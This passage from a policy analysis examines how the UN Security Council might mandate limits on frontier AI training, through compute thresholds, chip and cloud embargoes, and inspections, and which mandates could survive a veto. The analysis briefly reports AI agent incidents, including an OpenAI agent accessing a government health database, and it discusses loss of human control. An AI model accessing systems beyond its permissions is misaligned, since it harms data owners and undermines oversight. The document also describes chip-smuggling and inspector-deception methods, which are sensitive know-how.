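| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6 days |

At the start, a developer with the largest unregistered cluster would need four years to reach the threshold. Five years later, the same equipment could produce an equally capable system in a week. Progress may be less regular. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

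For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. If the Council adopted this idea, it would be ordering every government to limit what scientists may study and publish. That duty would be far more intrusive than anything in Resolution 1540, and it would probably face court challenges in many countries.

Without research limits, the threshold would need frequent revision. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would lower it when a model matched earlier performance with less computation. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can make an urgent change for thirty days, after which the governing council must approve it. Security Council committees are slower because they decide by consensus. The Security Council could instead adapt the snapback procedure and let an expert revision take effect unless the committee voted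 to stop it. States would then accept a duty that could change without their agreement, which governments that already object to Council legislation would surely oppose.

A training threshold also misses some increases in ability, because developers can get better answers from a finished model by giving it more computing time for each question. Developers can split a large training run among several sites, so inspectors would have to add up related runs, which would require access to company records.

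### A sanctions resolution against one state

In the second kind of mandate, the Council would name a state outside the agreement, determine that its uninspected AI training threatens the peace, and demand that it stop the training and admit inspectors. The Council would then use Article 41 to require all other states to cut off the equipment and services that the training needs. As with North Korea, a committee would maintain the sanctions lists and grant exemptions, for example for hospitals.

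Such an embargo looks promising because the supply chain depends on so few companies. MIRI explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML is the only manufacturer of the machines TSMC uses to print the most advanced ones.

| Embargoed item | Main suppliers | Likely way around the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia (United States) and TSMC (Taiwan) | Resale through other countries |
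| High-speed memory for those chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Removal from finished products |
| Chip-making machines | ASML (Netherlands), with other tools from American and Japanese firms | Second-hand machines and spare parts |
| Rented computing power | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | Front companies with accounts abroad |

China would have to take part, because Huawei and other Chinese companies also make AI chips and rent out computing power. Taiwan's government has no seat at the UN, so the Council's decision would cover TSMC's factories only if Taiwan chose to apply it. Taiwan applied the sanctions on North Korea, and it would probably cooperate again if the United States supported the embargo.

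Rented computing power is the hardest item to control, because no goods cross a border for customs officers to inspect. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that cloud companies verify the identity of large customers and check them against the UN's sanctions list. Banks already do this, but in 2024 the American authorities fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures in its customer checks, which suggests that even a heavily regulated industry does it unevenly. A developer in a holdout state could also avoid the list by renting through an unlisted company.

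The embargo would do little about chips that the holdout already owned. Unlike oil, which a country burns and has to replace, a chip can keep working for years. Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. A state that had never joined would have no such duty, so the Council would have to order the handover itself.

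### How much an embargo would leak

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about where chips go after the first sale.

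Court cases give firmer evidence about methods. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips with false labels and paperwork. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that the scheme involved about $2.5 billion in sales and that the accused had used dummy machines to deceive inspectors. If that is right, an inspector who only counts machines in a warehouse can be fooled.

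Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in foreign data centres, often lawfully, because the American rules mainly controlled shipments. The rules have changed too. On the day prosecutors announced the December case, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, one of the smuggled models, to approved Chinese customers. A Council embargo would be more stable in one respect, because no single government could lift it.

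These cases are an imperfect guide to a UN embargo because China is a huge market with its own chip industry, and its government opposes the American controls. A smaller holdout would have fewer middlemen and less money, and every other state would have a legal duty to stop the trade. But an embargo can depend heavily on a single neighbour, as the record on North Korea shows.

The damage from leakage depends on the threshold. Running at half their peak speed, 1,000 H100 chips, less than 1 per cent of the middle estimate for smuggling in 2024, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. A run of 10²⁶, which is probably closer to the scale of recent frontier systems, would take the same chips more than six years. An embargo could therefore keep a small state away from the frontier for some time, but it could not enforce a threshold as low as MIRI's. As training methods improved,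 the embargo would become less effective at the higher level too.

### Inspectors and something to inspect

Nuclear sanctions depended on evidence that AI inspectors could not yet provide.

| What the Council relied on | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable object | Kilograms of uranium or plutonium, and the level of enrichment | Number of chips and amount of computation, which companies mostly report themselves |
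| An inspectorate | The IAEA, with legal rights of access in most countries | None |
| An agreed definition of violation | Breach of the NPT or a safeguards agreement | None |

Chips are reasonably easy to count, because frontier training needs thousands of them and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is difficult to hide. It is harder to establish what the chips are being used for. Uranium enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but a data centre training a new model can look identical from outside to one answering customers' questions.

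Al Ramiah and colleagues describe devices that could sit beside each chip and keep a secure record of its calculations, so that inspectors could check the total without seeing a company's secrets. Because these devices would take several years to develop, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. The Council can order a state to grant that access, but it would still have to find people to carry out the inspections.

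National bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute have some of the necessary skills. But they usually work with the developer's consent, and a state outside the agreement could dismiss their findings as the work of a rival government. The same complaint weakened the coalition that replaced the UN panel on North Korea.

At present AI resembles biological weapons more than nuclear ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares agreements that have inspectors with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The Soviet Union belonged to that convention while running a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff. Other governments learned the programme's full scale only after two scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect commercial secrets and partly because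 it thought cheats could still hide their work. AI companies would probably raise both objections.

In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that had American support. No inspectorate could check Russia's accusation. Only Russia and China voted in favour of an investigation. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Without an inspectorate to check it, a complaint about a secret training run could end the same way, with each government voting according to its alliances.

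### What the UN's scientific panel can supply

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual assessment of existing research on AI's risks, benefits and effects. The Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters and told it not to prescribe policy.

The panel could still help with a mandate. If its members agreed that certain systems gave real help to people planning biological or cyber attacks, their assessment would support a threat determination better than a company's account of its own product. The panel could also estimate how quickly training is becoming more efficient, which a committee would need to know before revising a threshold. Because its members come from many countries, governments might find their estimates harder to dismiss than those of an American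 or Chinese institute.

The panel cannot do the work of the IAEA. It has no right to enter a data centre, demand records or find that a state has broken a rule, and its terms exclude the military systems that governments are most likely to hide. The NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that the Council has no systematic way to draw on scientific work elsewhere in the UN. The Council could invite the panel's members to brief it, but to get inspections it would have to create a new body or persuade states to create one by treaty.

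### What published proposals say about the Council

The MIRI draft contains the most detailed plan for states that do not join. Article I would deny them AI chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to superintelligence, and require the parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in those states. Scher and colleagues want a stricter rule than the NPT's because four states outside that treaty have acquired nuclear weapons, and they think even one superintelligence would be too many.

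Under Article XI, a governing council that initially consists of the United States and China may call for sanctions when a party breaks the rules. The commentary suggests the council could refer its recommendations to the UN Security Council, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can. Article XII covers both parties and non-parties. It lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps states should normally try before taking "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres. In an emergency, states could skip the appeal.

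The draft gives the Security Council too small a role. It justifies protective action by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, but training a model that might become dangerous is hard to describe as an armed attack or an imminent one. The parties could agree not to treat strikes on one another as aggression, but under the consent rule their agreement would not bind a state that had refused to join. Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII as a precedent, but it empowers the Council, not a coalition acting alone. Without Council approval, an air strike on a non-party's data centre would probably be illegal.

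Wasil and colleagues are more cautious. They observe that nuclear and chemical inspectors depend on the Council for enforcement, and that deadlock in the Council left Syria's use of chemical weapons largely unresolved. They ask how far an AI institution should rely on the Council, its own powers or individual members, but do not choose among them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely mainly on the supply chain. They propose that an oversight body under the G7, the OECD or the UN set export rules, that national agencies enforce them, and that chips stop working when a licence expires. They mention the Council mainly as the body that nuclear and chemical violations eventually reach. Without a Council vote, their approach could restrain a holdout that needed foreign chips, but it would not legally oblige an unwilling supplier country to stop selling them.

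Punzi wants the Council to widen Resolution 1540 so that it explicitly covers AI's effect on the development and spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Nicolini offers two options. The first is to amend the resolution's definitions and enlarge its committee's mandate. This would use duties that governments already understand, but it might stretch the resolution too far. The second is a new Council resolution on emerging technologies that would, among other things, require states to control access to cloud computing for AI training. It comes closest to the general duty described here, but it mainly concerns AI-enabled weapons, and its outline includes neither a threat determination nor a reference to Chapter VII.

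No government or scholar appears to have published a draft Chapter VII resolution on frontier AI.

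## What the permanent members have said about AI in the Council

The Security Council has discussed AI every year since 2023 but appears never to have adopted a resolution on it. The permanent members' statements at these meetings are the best public guide to what they might accept, although governments sometimes concede more in private negotiations. The United States has changed its position most. It led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024 but now rejects any global control of AI. China asks for international rules, while Russia has questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all. France and the United Kingdom want more cooperation, but neither appears to have proposed a binding mandate.

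### Meetings without a resolution

The United Kingdom chaired the Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea of a new UN agency for AI, perhaps modelled on the IAEA, but the Council took no decision. It has since continued to discuss AI without taking one.

| Date | Meeting or text | Main subject | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
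| 18 July 2023 | Meeting chaired by the United Kingdom | Risks and opportunities of AI | Statements by individual members |
| 19 December 2024 | Briefing convened by the United States | AI's effects on peace and security | Statements by individual members |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate chaired by South Korea | Military AI, disinformation and unequal access | Statements by individual members |
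| 31 December 2025 | Joint statement | AI and the Council's responsibilities | A text from four of the fifteen members |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue | Using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts | An exchange of views |
| 23 September 2026 | Briefing convened by France | Safety of frontier AI | Statements by individual members |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate chaired by Latvia | Conflict resolution and new technology | Statements by individual members |

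Slovenia organised the joint statement as its two-year term on the Council ended. Denmark, France and Greece supported it, and France was the only permanent member to do so. According to the Stimson Center, the four states promised to "remain seized of" AI's implications for the Council's work, which means keeping the subject under consideration, but took no position on how to govern AI. The Center links this caution to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

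The informal dialogue of September 2026 covered an easier subject, practical uses of AI in the Council's own work. The NYU Center on International Cooperation thinks this may be the Council's least contested starting point, because the permanent members are developing military AI and will resist rules on it. It also reports that they lack consensus on creating a dedicated AI body or agenda item.

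Three weeks later, France convened a meeting that *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes as the Council's first focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting followed the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving AI agents. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

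The November debate returned to armed conflict. Huế Ngày Nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026) reports that representatives of 85 UN members took part, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross and Microsoft. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres also asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of verifying its risks, and a framework with independent oversight. He said that the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility. The Secretary-General has no vote in the Council, and the two countries he most obviously meant can each veto a resolution.

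### The American reversal

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a draft resolution from the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 120 other countries backed it. That December the United States made AI the subject of a signature event during its month as Council president.

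The US position changed after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this view to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the plan, many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation and were increasingly influenced by China. The administration preferred to spread American technology, and its standards with it.

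In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Only Paraguay joined it in opposing them, and the vote was 117 to 2. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China (AP 2026). The panel only assesses research, so the American objection extends to bodies that have no power to regulate.

Kratsios repeated the rejection at the Council in September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He saw no reason to pause development and told other governments to pass their own laws.

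In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, "superintelligence" means a hypothetical AI that could destroy humanity. But Trump had proposed a day earlier that governments use the word as a new name for AI in general, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* explains. Kratsios was therefore rejecting global control of today's systems too.

The American position still allows some cooperation. Kratsios supported international dialogue and the sharing of best practices. In his General Assembly speech of September 2025, Trump proposed an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. In February 2026, the United States told the Assembly to concentrate on the UN's "core missions", including international peace and security, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names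 Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). A sponsor could argue that a narrow Council resolution on AI and biological weapons fits those missions. That argument would be hard to extend to a general regime for frontier AI, because Kratsios's warning against a drift towards global governance expressly covered "this forum", the Security Council.

### China's request for rules and complaint of monopoly

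China has been more consistent. At the Council's first meeting on AI, its delegate said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called in September 2026 for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

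Fu also complained that the opposing position would serve an attempt by "some major powers" to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). He did not name the United States, but CNews reasonably infers that he meant it, since Trump had told the General Assembly that his country was far ahead of China in AI and intended to stay there.

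China therefore wants both more safety rules and wider access to the technology, and these goals can conflict. For example, China would probably see a US-designed chip embargo as further evidence of monopoly, even if its stated purpose was safety.

It is also unclear how far China's support for oversight goes. Governments could provide everything Fu requested through national laws and voluntary cooperation, without a Council decision. China risks little by making a general call for rules while the United States is certain to refuse them. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be much better evidence of its support, but China has not publicly made one.

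### Russia's doubts about the Council's role

At the Council's first meeting on AI, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should be discussing the subject. He argued that AI needed a professional and scientific discussion, which might take years and was already under way in specialised forums.

That statement is now more than three years old, but Russia's later conduct is consistent with it. In February 2026 Russia supported the appointment of the scientific panel, which reports to the General Assembly. In November it sponsored an Assembly text supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN members. Russia seems comfortable with the UN discussing AI as long as it does so in forums that cannot impose binding duties.

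Russia's UN ambassador has said that Russia sees no reason for additional restrictions on military AI, according to the Russian news site 72news (2026).

### France's argument and Britain's change of emphasis

France gave the clearest reason for bringing frontier AI to the Council when it argued in September 2026 that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation explains that this reasoning places the technology within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The argument builds on the danger that prompted Resolution 1540 and does not depend on predictions about loss of control.

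A year earlier France had sounded more enthusiastic about AI. Its delegate called it "the major technological revolution of our century" and pointed to an international partnership on AI that France had launched with Canada, according to the United Nations. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. He does not appear to have asked the Council to write it, so while France has argued for discussing AI in the Council, it has apparently not yet argued for a Chapter VII mandate.

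Britain was the most explicit supporter of international rules in 2023. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, told the Council that governments "urgently need to shape the global governance of transformative technologies". In February 2025, however, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. That September, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and that terrorists as well as diplomats now had superhuman expertise on their phones. The only way forward he offered was resilience, which a country can largely build for itself.

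In September 2026 Ed Miliband, then Britain's foreign secretary, told the Council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He stressed the need for government action more strongly than Lammy had, but the G20 has no power to bind states. The technology companies made the clearest calls for common standards at that Council meeting.

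### What Altman, Amodei and Bengio asked for

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, briefed the Council on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their requests.

Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and how dangerous they are. He also asked for fast and accurate reporting of AI incidents, and for secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe and monitor it. Such a rule would restrict OpenAI too, although how much would depend largely on who judged the evidence.

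Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents. The ban would partly repeat the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540. Verification would add more, because the convention has no inspectors.

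Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He had also briefed the Council in September 2025. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of that meeting, records him saying AI systems might surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years. He said rival countries would need ways to check one another's compliance, as they had with nuclear weapons. He also said he and more than 200 others had called for international "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that governments should forbid.

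All three briefers in 2026 asked for incident reporting, the most widely shared request. It is also one of the least demanding, since a government can report an accident without limiting what its companies train. None of the three appears to have asked the Council to use Chapter VII. The two executives had a commercial interest, because a large company can meet common standards more easily than a small rival. But their requests overlapped heavily with those of Bengio, who works at a university and runs a non-profit research project, so commercial interest cannot fully explain them.

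### Latvia's remark and the informal expert group

Latvia took over the Council's monthly presidency in November 2026. Its ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, told reporters that the Council did not intend to create global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly. She expected the effect of new technologies on peace and security to stay on the Council's agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

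Her remark describes the Council's present intentions and does not limit its legal powers. Latvia has no veto, and a month as president gives it no authority to interpret the Charter. The remark is still useful evidence of those intentions, because the president prepares the month's work with all the other members and would have heard of any serious plan for a binding resolution. Leaving the rules to the Assembly would also mean that they could not bind a holdout.

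Latvia and Greece have created an informal expert group on emerging threats. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) calls it a group on technology, peace and security, and reports that it first met on 18 November, six days before the Latvian debate. The Council has had informal expert groups on women and security since 2016 and on climate and security since 2020. In these groups, members' diplomats exchange information with UN staff and specialists, but the groups can't adopt resolutions or give states orders.

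The new group could give diplomats regular access to technical advice. The NYU Center on International Cooperation identified the lack of such advice as one of the Council's main gaps. The group could also keep AI under discussion between large meetings. It has no right to inspect a company or demand records, so it is much weaker than the old panel on North Korea. Its leadership will also change when Greece's term on the Council ends in December 2026.

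Such a body may achieve little if a permanent member objects to its subject. The climate group, for example, had been meeting for about a year when Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate and security in December 2021, although twelve members voted for it.

### Agreement against limits on military AI

General Assembly votes in late 2025 showed some agreement among the permanent members that is not evident in their speeches to the Council. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against a text demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does not list China among the opponents.

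Russia and the United States also opposed a broader text on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Its main practical step was to arrange informal talks in Geneva. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This time, the United States said the new text risked leading to a global regime with centralised control.

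The governments that voted against the nuclear text may have objected only to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals, not to human control of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had publicly committed themselves in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. Even so, four governments that disagree about much else were unwilling to accept a non-binding demand on their own weapons, which matters for any AI mandate that would cover military laboratories.

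### The US–China dialogue and the vote on Russia's text

Trump received President Xi Jinping of China at the White House on 24 September 2026, the day after their representatives disagreed in the Council. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement of 26 September used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

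The channel deals with the same subject as the briefers' most common request, so the two countries seem able to agree on a narrow safety measure. It is weaker evidence that they would agree in the Council, because it involves only the two of them and either can withdraw. It also sets no precedent for giving an international body authority over American companies, which Kratsios had rejected.

States divided differently over Russia's text. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes every UN member, approved it on 24 November. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that 79 states voted in favour and 57 against, with 42 abstaining, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the text, and China, India and Brazil voted for it.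 Chumakov said that Western countries opposed it, particularly over technology sharing and development aid.

The draft has thirteen points and excludes military uses. It affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, calls for developing countries to have more access, and opposes a monopoly by a few states and companies. That last point closely matches Fu's complaint in the Council.

The 57 votes against are a poor measure of opposition to international work on AI. Many Western governments had voted in February to appoint the panel that Russia's text supports. Some probably objected to the passages on technology sharing, or to helping Russia and North Korea present themselves as leaders on AI. The 79 votes in favour are equally hard to interpret, because a government could support access to AI without wanting limits on it. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December 2026.

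## Which AI mandates could survive a veto

The Security Council has apparently never voted on an AI mandate, so how one would fare has to be inferred from the permanent members' interests, their speeches and their votes on other subjects. These suggest that a general cap on frontier training would fail but one or two narrower mandates might pass.

### The argument that no mandate can pass

The argument for impossibility has three premises:

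1. A general AI mandate would bind the permanent members as well as everyone else.
2. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, will not accept binding limits on those developers.
3. Either country can veto the mandate.

If all three premises are true, the Council cannot adopt a general mandate. The third is the voting rule, which the UN's founders meant to protect the great powers in this way. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) quotes a joint statement by the governments that sponsored the founding conference in 1945. They said that nobody could expect the permanent members to take on such serious duties because of a decision "in which they had not concurred".

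The second premise has to mean that a permanent member would veto a resolution, not just dislike it, because a member can abstain and let a resolution through. In January 2020 the Council adopted Resolution 2504, on aid to Syria, although four of the five permanent members abstained. According to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a resolution could pass even if all five abstained. But the United States has flatly rejected global controls on AI, so it is very unlikely to abstain on a resolution that would limit its own companies.

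Even a government that worried about AI would have a reason to refuse a binding cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states will want a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. He recommends a treaty that allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. A state cannot withdraw from a Council decision. If the United States accepted a cap without an end date, it would need the consent of China and Russia to lift it, and China would likewise need American consent. An expiry date would solve that problem, but any permanent member could then end the cap by vetoing its renewal.

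### Rules that bind everyone and burden others

A rule can bind every state equally and still require very little change from some of them. Resolution 1540 obliges the United States and China to control weapons materials, but both already had such controls, and the resolution did not restrict their arsenals. The United States wrote Resolution 1373. The permanent members have also imposed limits they did not accept themselves, as when they ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium while all five continued to enrich it.

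These cases show that the first premise is too weak to support the conclusion. The permanent members need some reason to think a rule will do them more harm than good before they veto it, and the fact that it binds them is not enough.

A frontier AI mandate modeled on Resolution 1540 would probably give the United States and China a reason to veto it. Resolution 1540 covers only non-state actors, which exempts nuclear arsenals because governments own them. Private companies own most frontier AI systems, and the most important of those companies are American and Chinese. The same formula would therefore put the heaviest burden on two countries with vetoes, while a country without a frontier developer would have little to do.

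For now, the veto makes it impossible to pass a mandate that limits frontier AI training itself, but a mandate against something that the United States and China both want to stop could survive.

### Four drafts and five possible vetoes

No government has stated a position on any of the four drafts below, so every entry is an inference from the country's interests, statements and past votes.

| Likely interest (inferred) | Cap on frontier training everywhere | Duty to keep dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors | Sanctions on a third state outside a US–Chinese agreement | Sanctions on a permanent member |
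|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against, because its companies have the most to lose | For, if the duty covers only weapons and major cyber attacks | For, to protect a bargain it has made | Veto if it is the target, and probably to protect Britain or France |
| China | Against, if the cap would keep it behind | For, if the duty leaves downloadable models alone | For, unless the target is a close partner | Veto if it is the target, and perhaps to protect Russia |
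| Russia | Against inspectors in its laboratories and a wider role for the Council | For, or an abstention | Uncertain, because it could gain by protecting the target | Veto if it is the target, and perhaps to protect China |
| France | Divided between support for rules and protection of its own developers and military work | For | For | Veto if it is the target |
| United Kingdom | Divided for similar reasons | For | For | Veto if it is the target |
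| Likely result | Veto | Could pass | Could pass if Russia abstains | Veto |

The veto record partly supports these guesses. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025, of which the Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 and the United States 94. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since 1989. China cast fifteen from 2007 to 2025, all alongside Russia. On several subjects China has abstained while Russia vetoed alone, so China may be less willing than Russia to block a draft by itself.

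A resolution capping frontier training could be modeled on *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The treaty itself would bind only the states that accepted it. The United States may veto a cap to protect its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. If China expected a US veto, it might vote for the cap because it would never have to comply. Its vote would therefore be weak evidence of whether it would accept inspectors.

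A draft imposing **a duty concerning non-state actors** has the best chance of avoiding a veto, and governments have already suggested parts of it. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) reports that Morocco told the Council in September 2025 it could consider an approach similar to Resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. At the same debate, China asked the Council to prioritize the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. The United States has proposed using AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons.

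The mandate would still be hard to word. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives export controls, security requirements and restrictions on open source as examples of measures against the spread of AI. Restrictions on open source would affect OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, because anyone can download and alter their models gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1. The sponsors would also have to define "non-state actor" more narrowly than Resolution 1540 does, for example by naming terrorist and criminal groups, or the duty would cover the leading AI companies.

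That change would make the draft easier to pass but less useful against a state outside the AI agreement. The state would have to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, but it could continue training such systems itself or let a licensed company do so.

Even weak texts on technology have been hard to negotiate. In October 2024 the Council adopted a presidential statement on scientific developments and peace. Such statements are non-binding but need the agreement of all fifteen members. According to Security Council Report, earlier drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports and referred to expert advice. The members removed both passages, along with a reference to the need to "anticipate" the effects of science. This is imperfect evidence about resolutions, which can pass without unanimity, but the members were bargaining over far less than a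 binding duty.

**Sanctions on a third state.** Suppose the United States and China had agreed to limit training and a smaller country refused to join. Scher and colleagues think that if the two countries stopped without restraining everyone else, the next competitor would catch up, probably in a couple of years. Both would therefore have a strong reason to support sanctions on the country that refused, just as they supported sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017.

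Russia would be the main obstacle. It might protect the holdout because the two were allies, or to get concessions from the United States and China. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that in nuclear enforcement, states with vetoes can shield their allies as well as themselves. The sponsors would only need Russia to abstain. They might achieve this by offering it a place in the agreement's governing body, which starts with only the United States and China in the plan by Scher and colleagues.

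A permanent member would veto any draft that imposed sanctions on it, however serious its conduct. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft that deplored its invasion of Ukraine, even though the draft imposed no sanctions. If the United States or China left an AI agreement and resumed training, the Council could debate the matter but could not order anyone to respond. An AI agreement would therefore need its own means of enforcement against its two most important members.

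### Why a party to the dispute may still vote

It seems unfair that a country can vote on measures against itself, and Article 27(3) of the Charter does require a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) explains that the duty applies only if:

- the decision is not procedural;
- it falls under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under Article 52(3), on regional settlement of local disputes;
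- there is a dispute;
- a Council member is a party to it.

A permanent member must abstain only if all four conditions hold. Sanctions come under Chapter VII, so they don't meet the second condition, and a permanent member they target may vote on them. A general mandate on AI would probably fail the third condition too, because it would set rules for everyone rather than settle a dispute. The exclusion of Chapter VII was deliberate. Article 27(3) grew out of a voting formula that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed at the Yalta conference in February 1945, and other states understood that the major powers should be able to block enforcement that might involve their own armed forces.

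Sponsors could try to move a case into Chapter VI. Article 34 lets the Council investigate a situation that might lead to a dispute or international friction. If China accused the United States of a secret training run, both would arguably have to abstain from a vote on whether to investigate. But the Council cannot impose sanctions under Chapter VI, so it would still need a Chapter VII vote to act on the findings.

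Council members have also largely stopped observing the abstention rule. Security Council Report counts eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and cites a scholar who found sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990. Argentina was a rare later case of compliance in 1960, when it cited the rule and did not vote on a resolution about Israel's capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina.

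Kato (2025) notes in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* that Russia's votes on Ukraine have revived interest in the rule. In November 2025, nine governments outside the Council complained about violations of it. The other permanent members have reason to be cautious, since a rule that stopped Russia from voting would someday stop them too. Even if every member followed the rule, the permanent members could still veto sanctions.

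Amending the Charter would not help in the near future. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Each of the five can therefore block any reduction of its own veto.

### Freezing a lead by law

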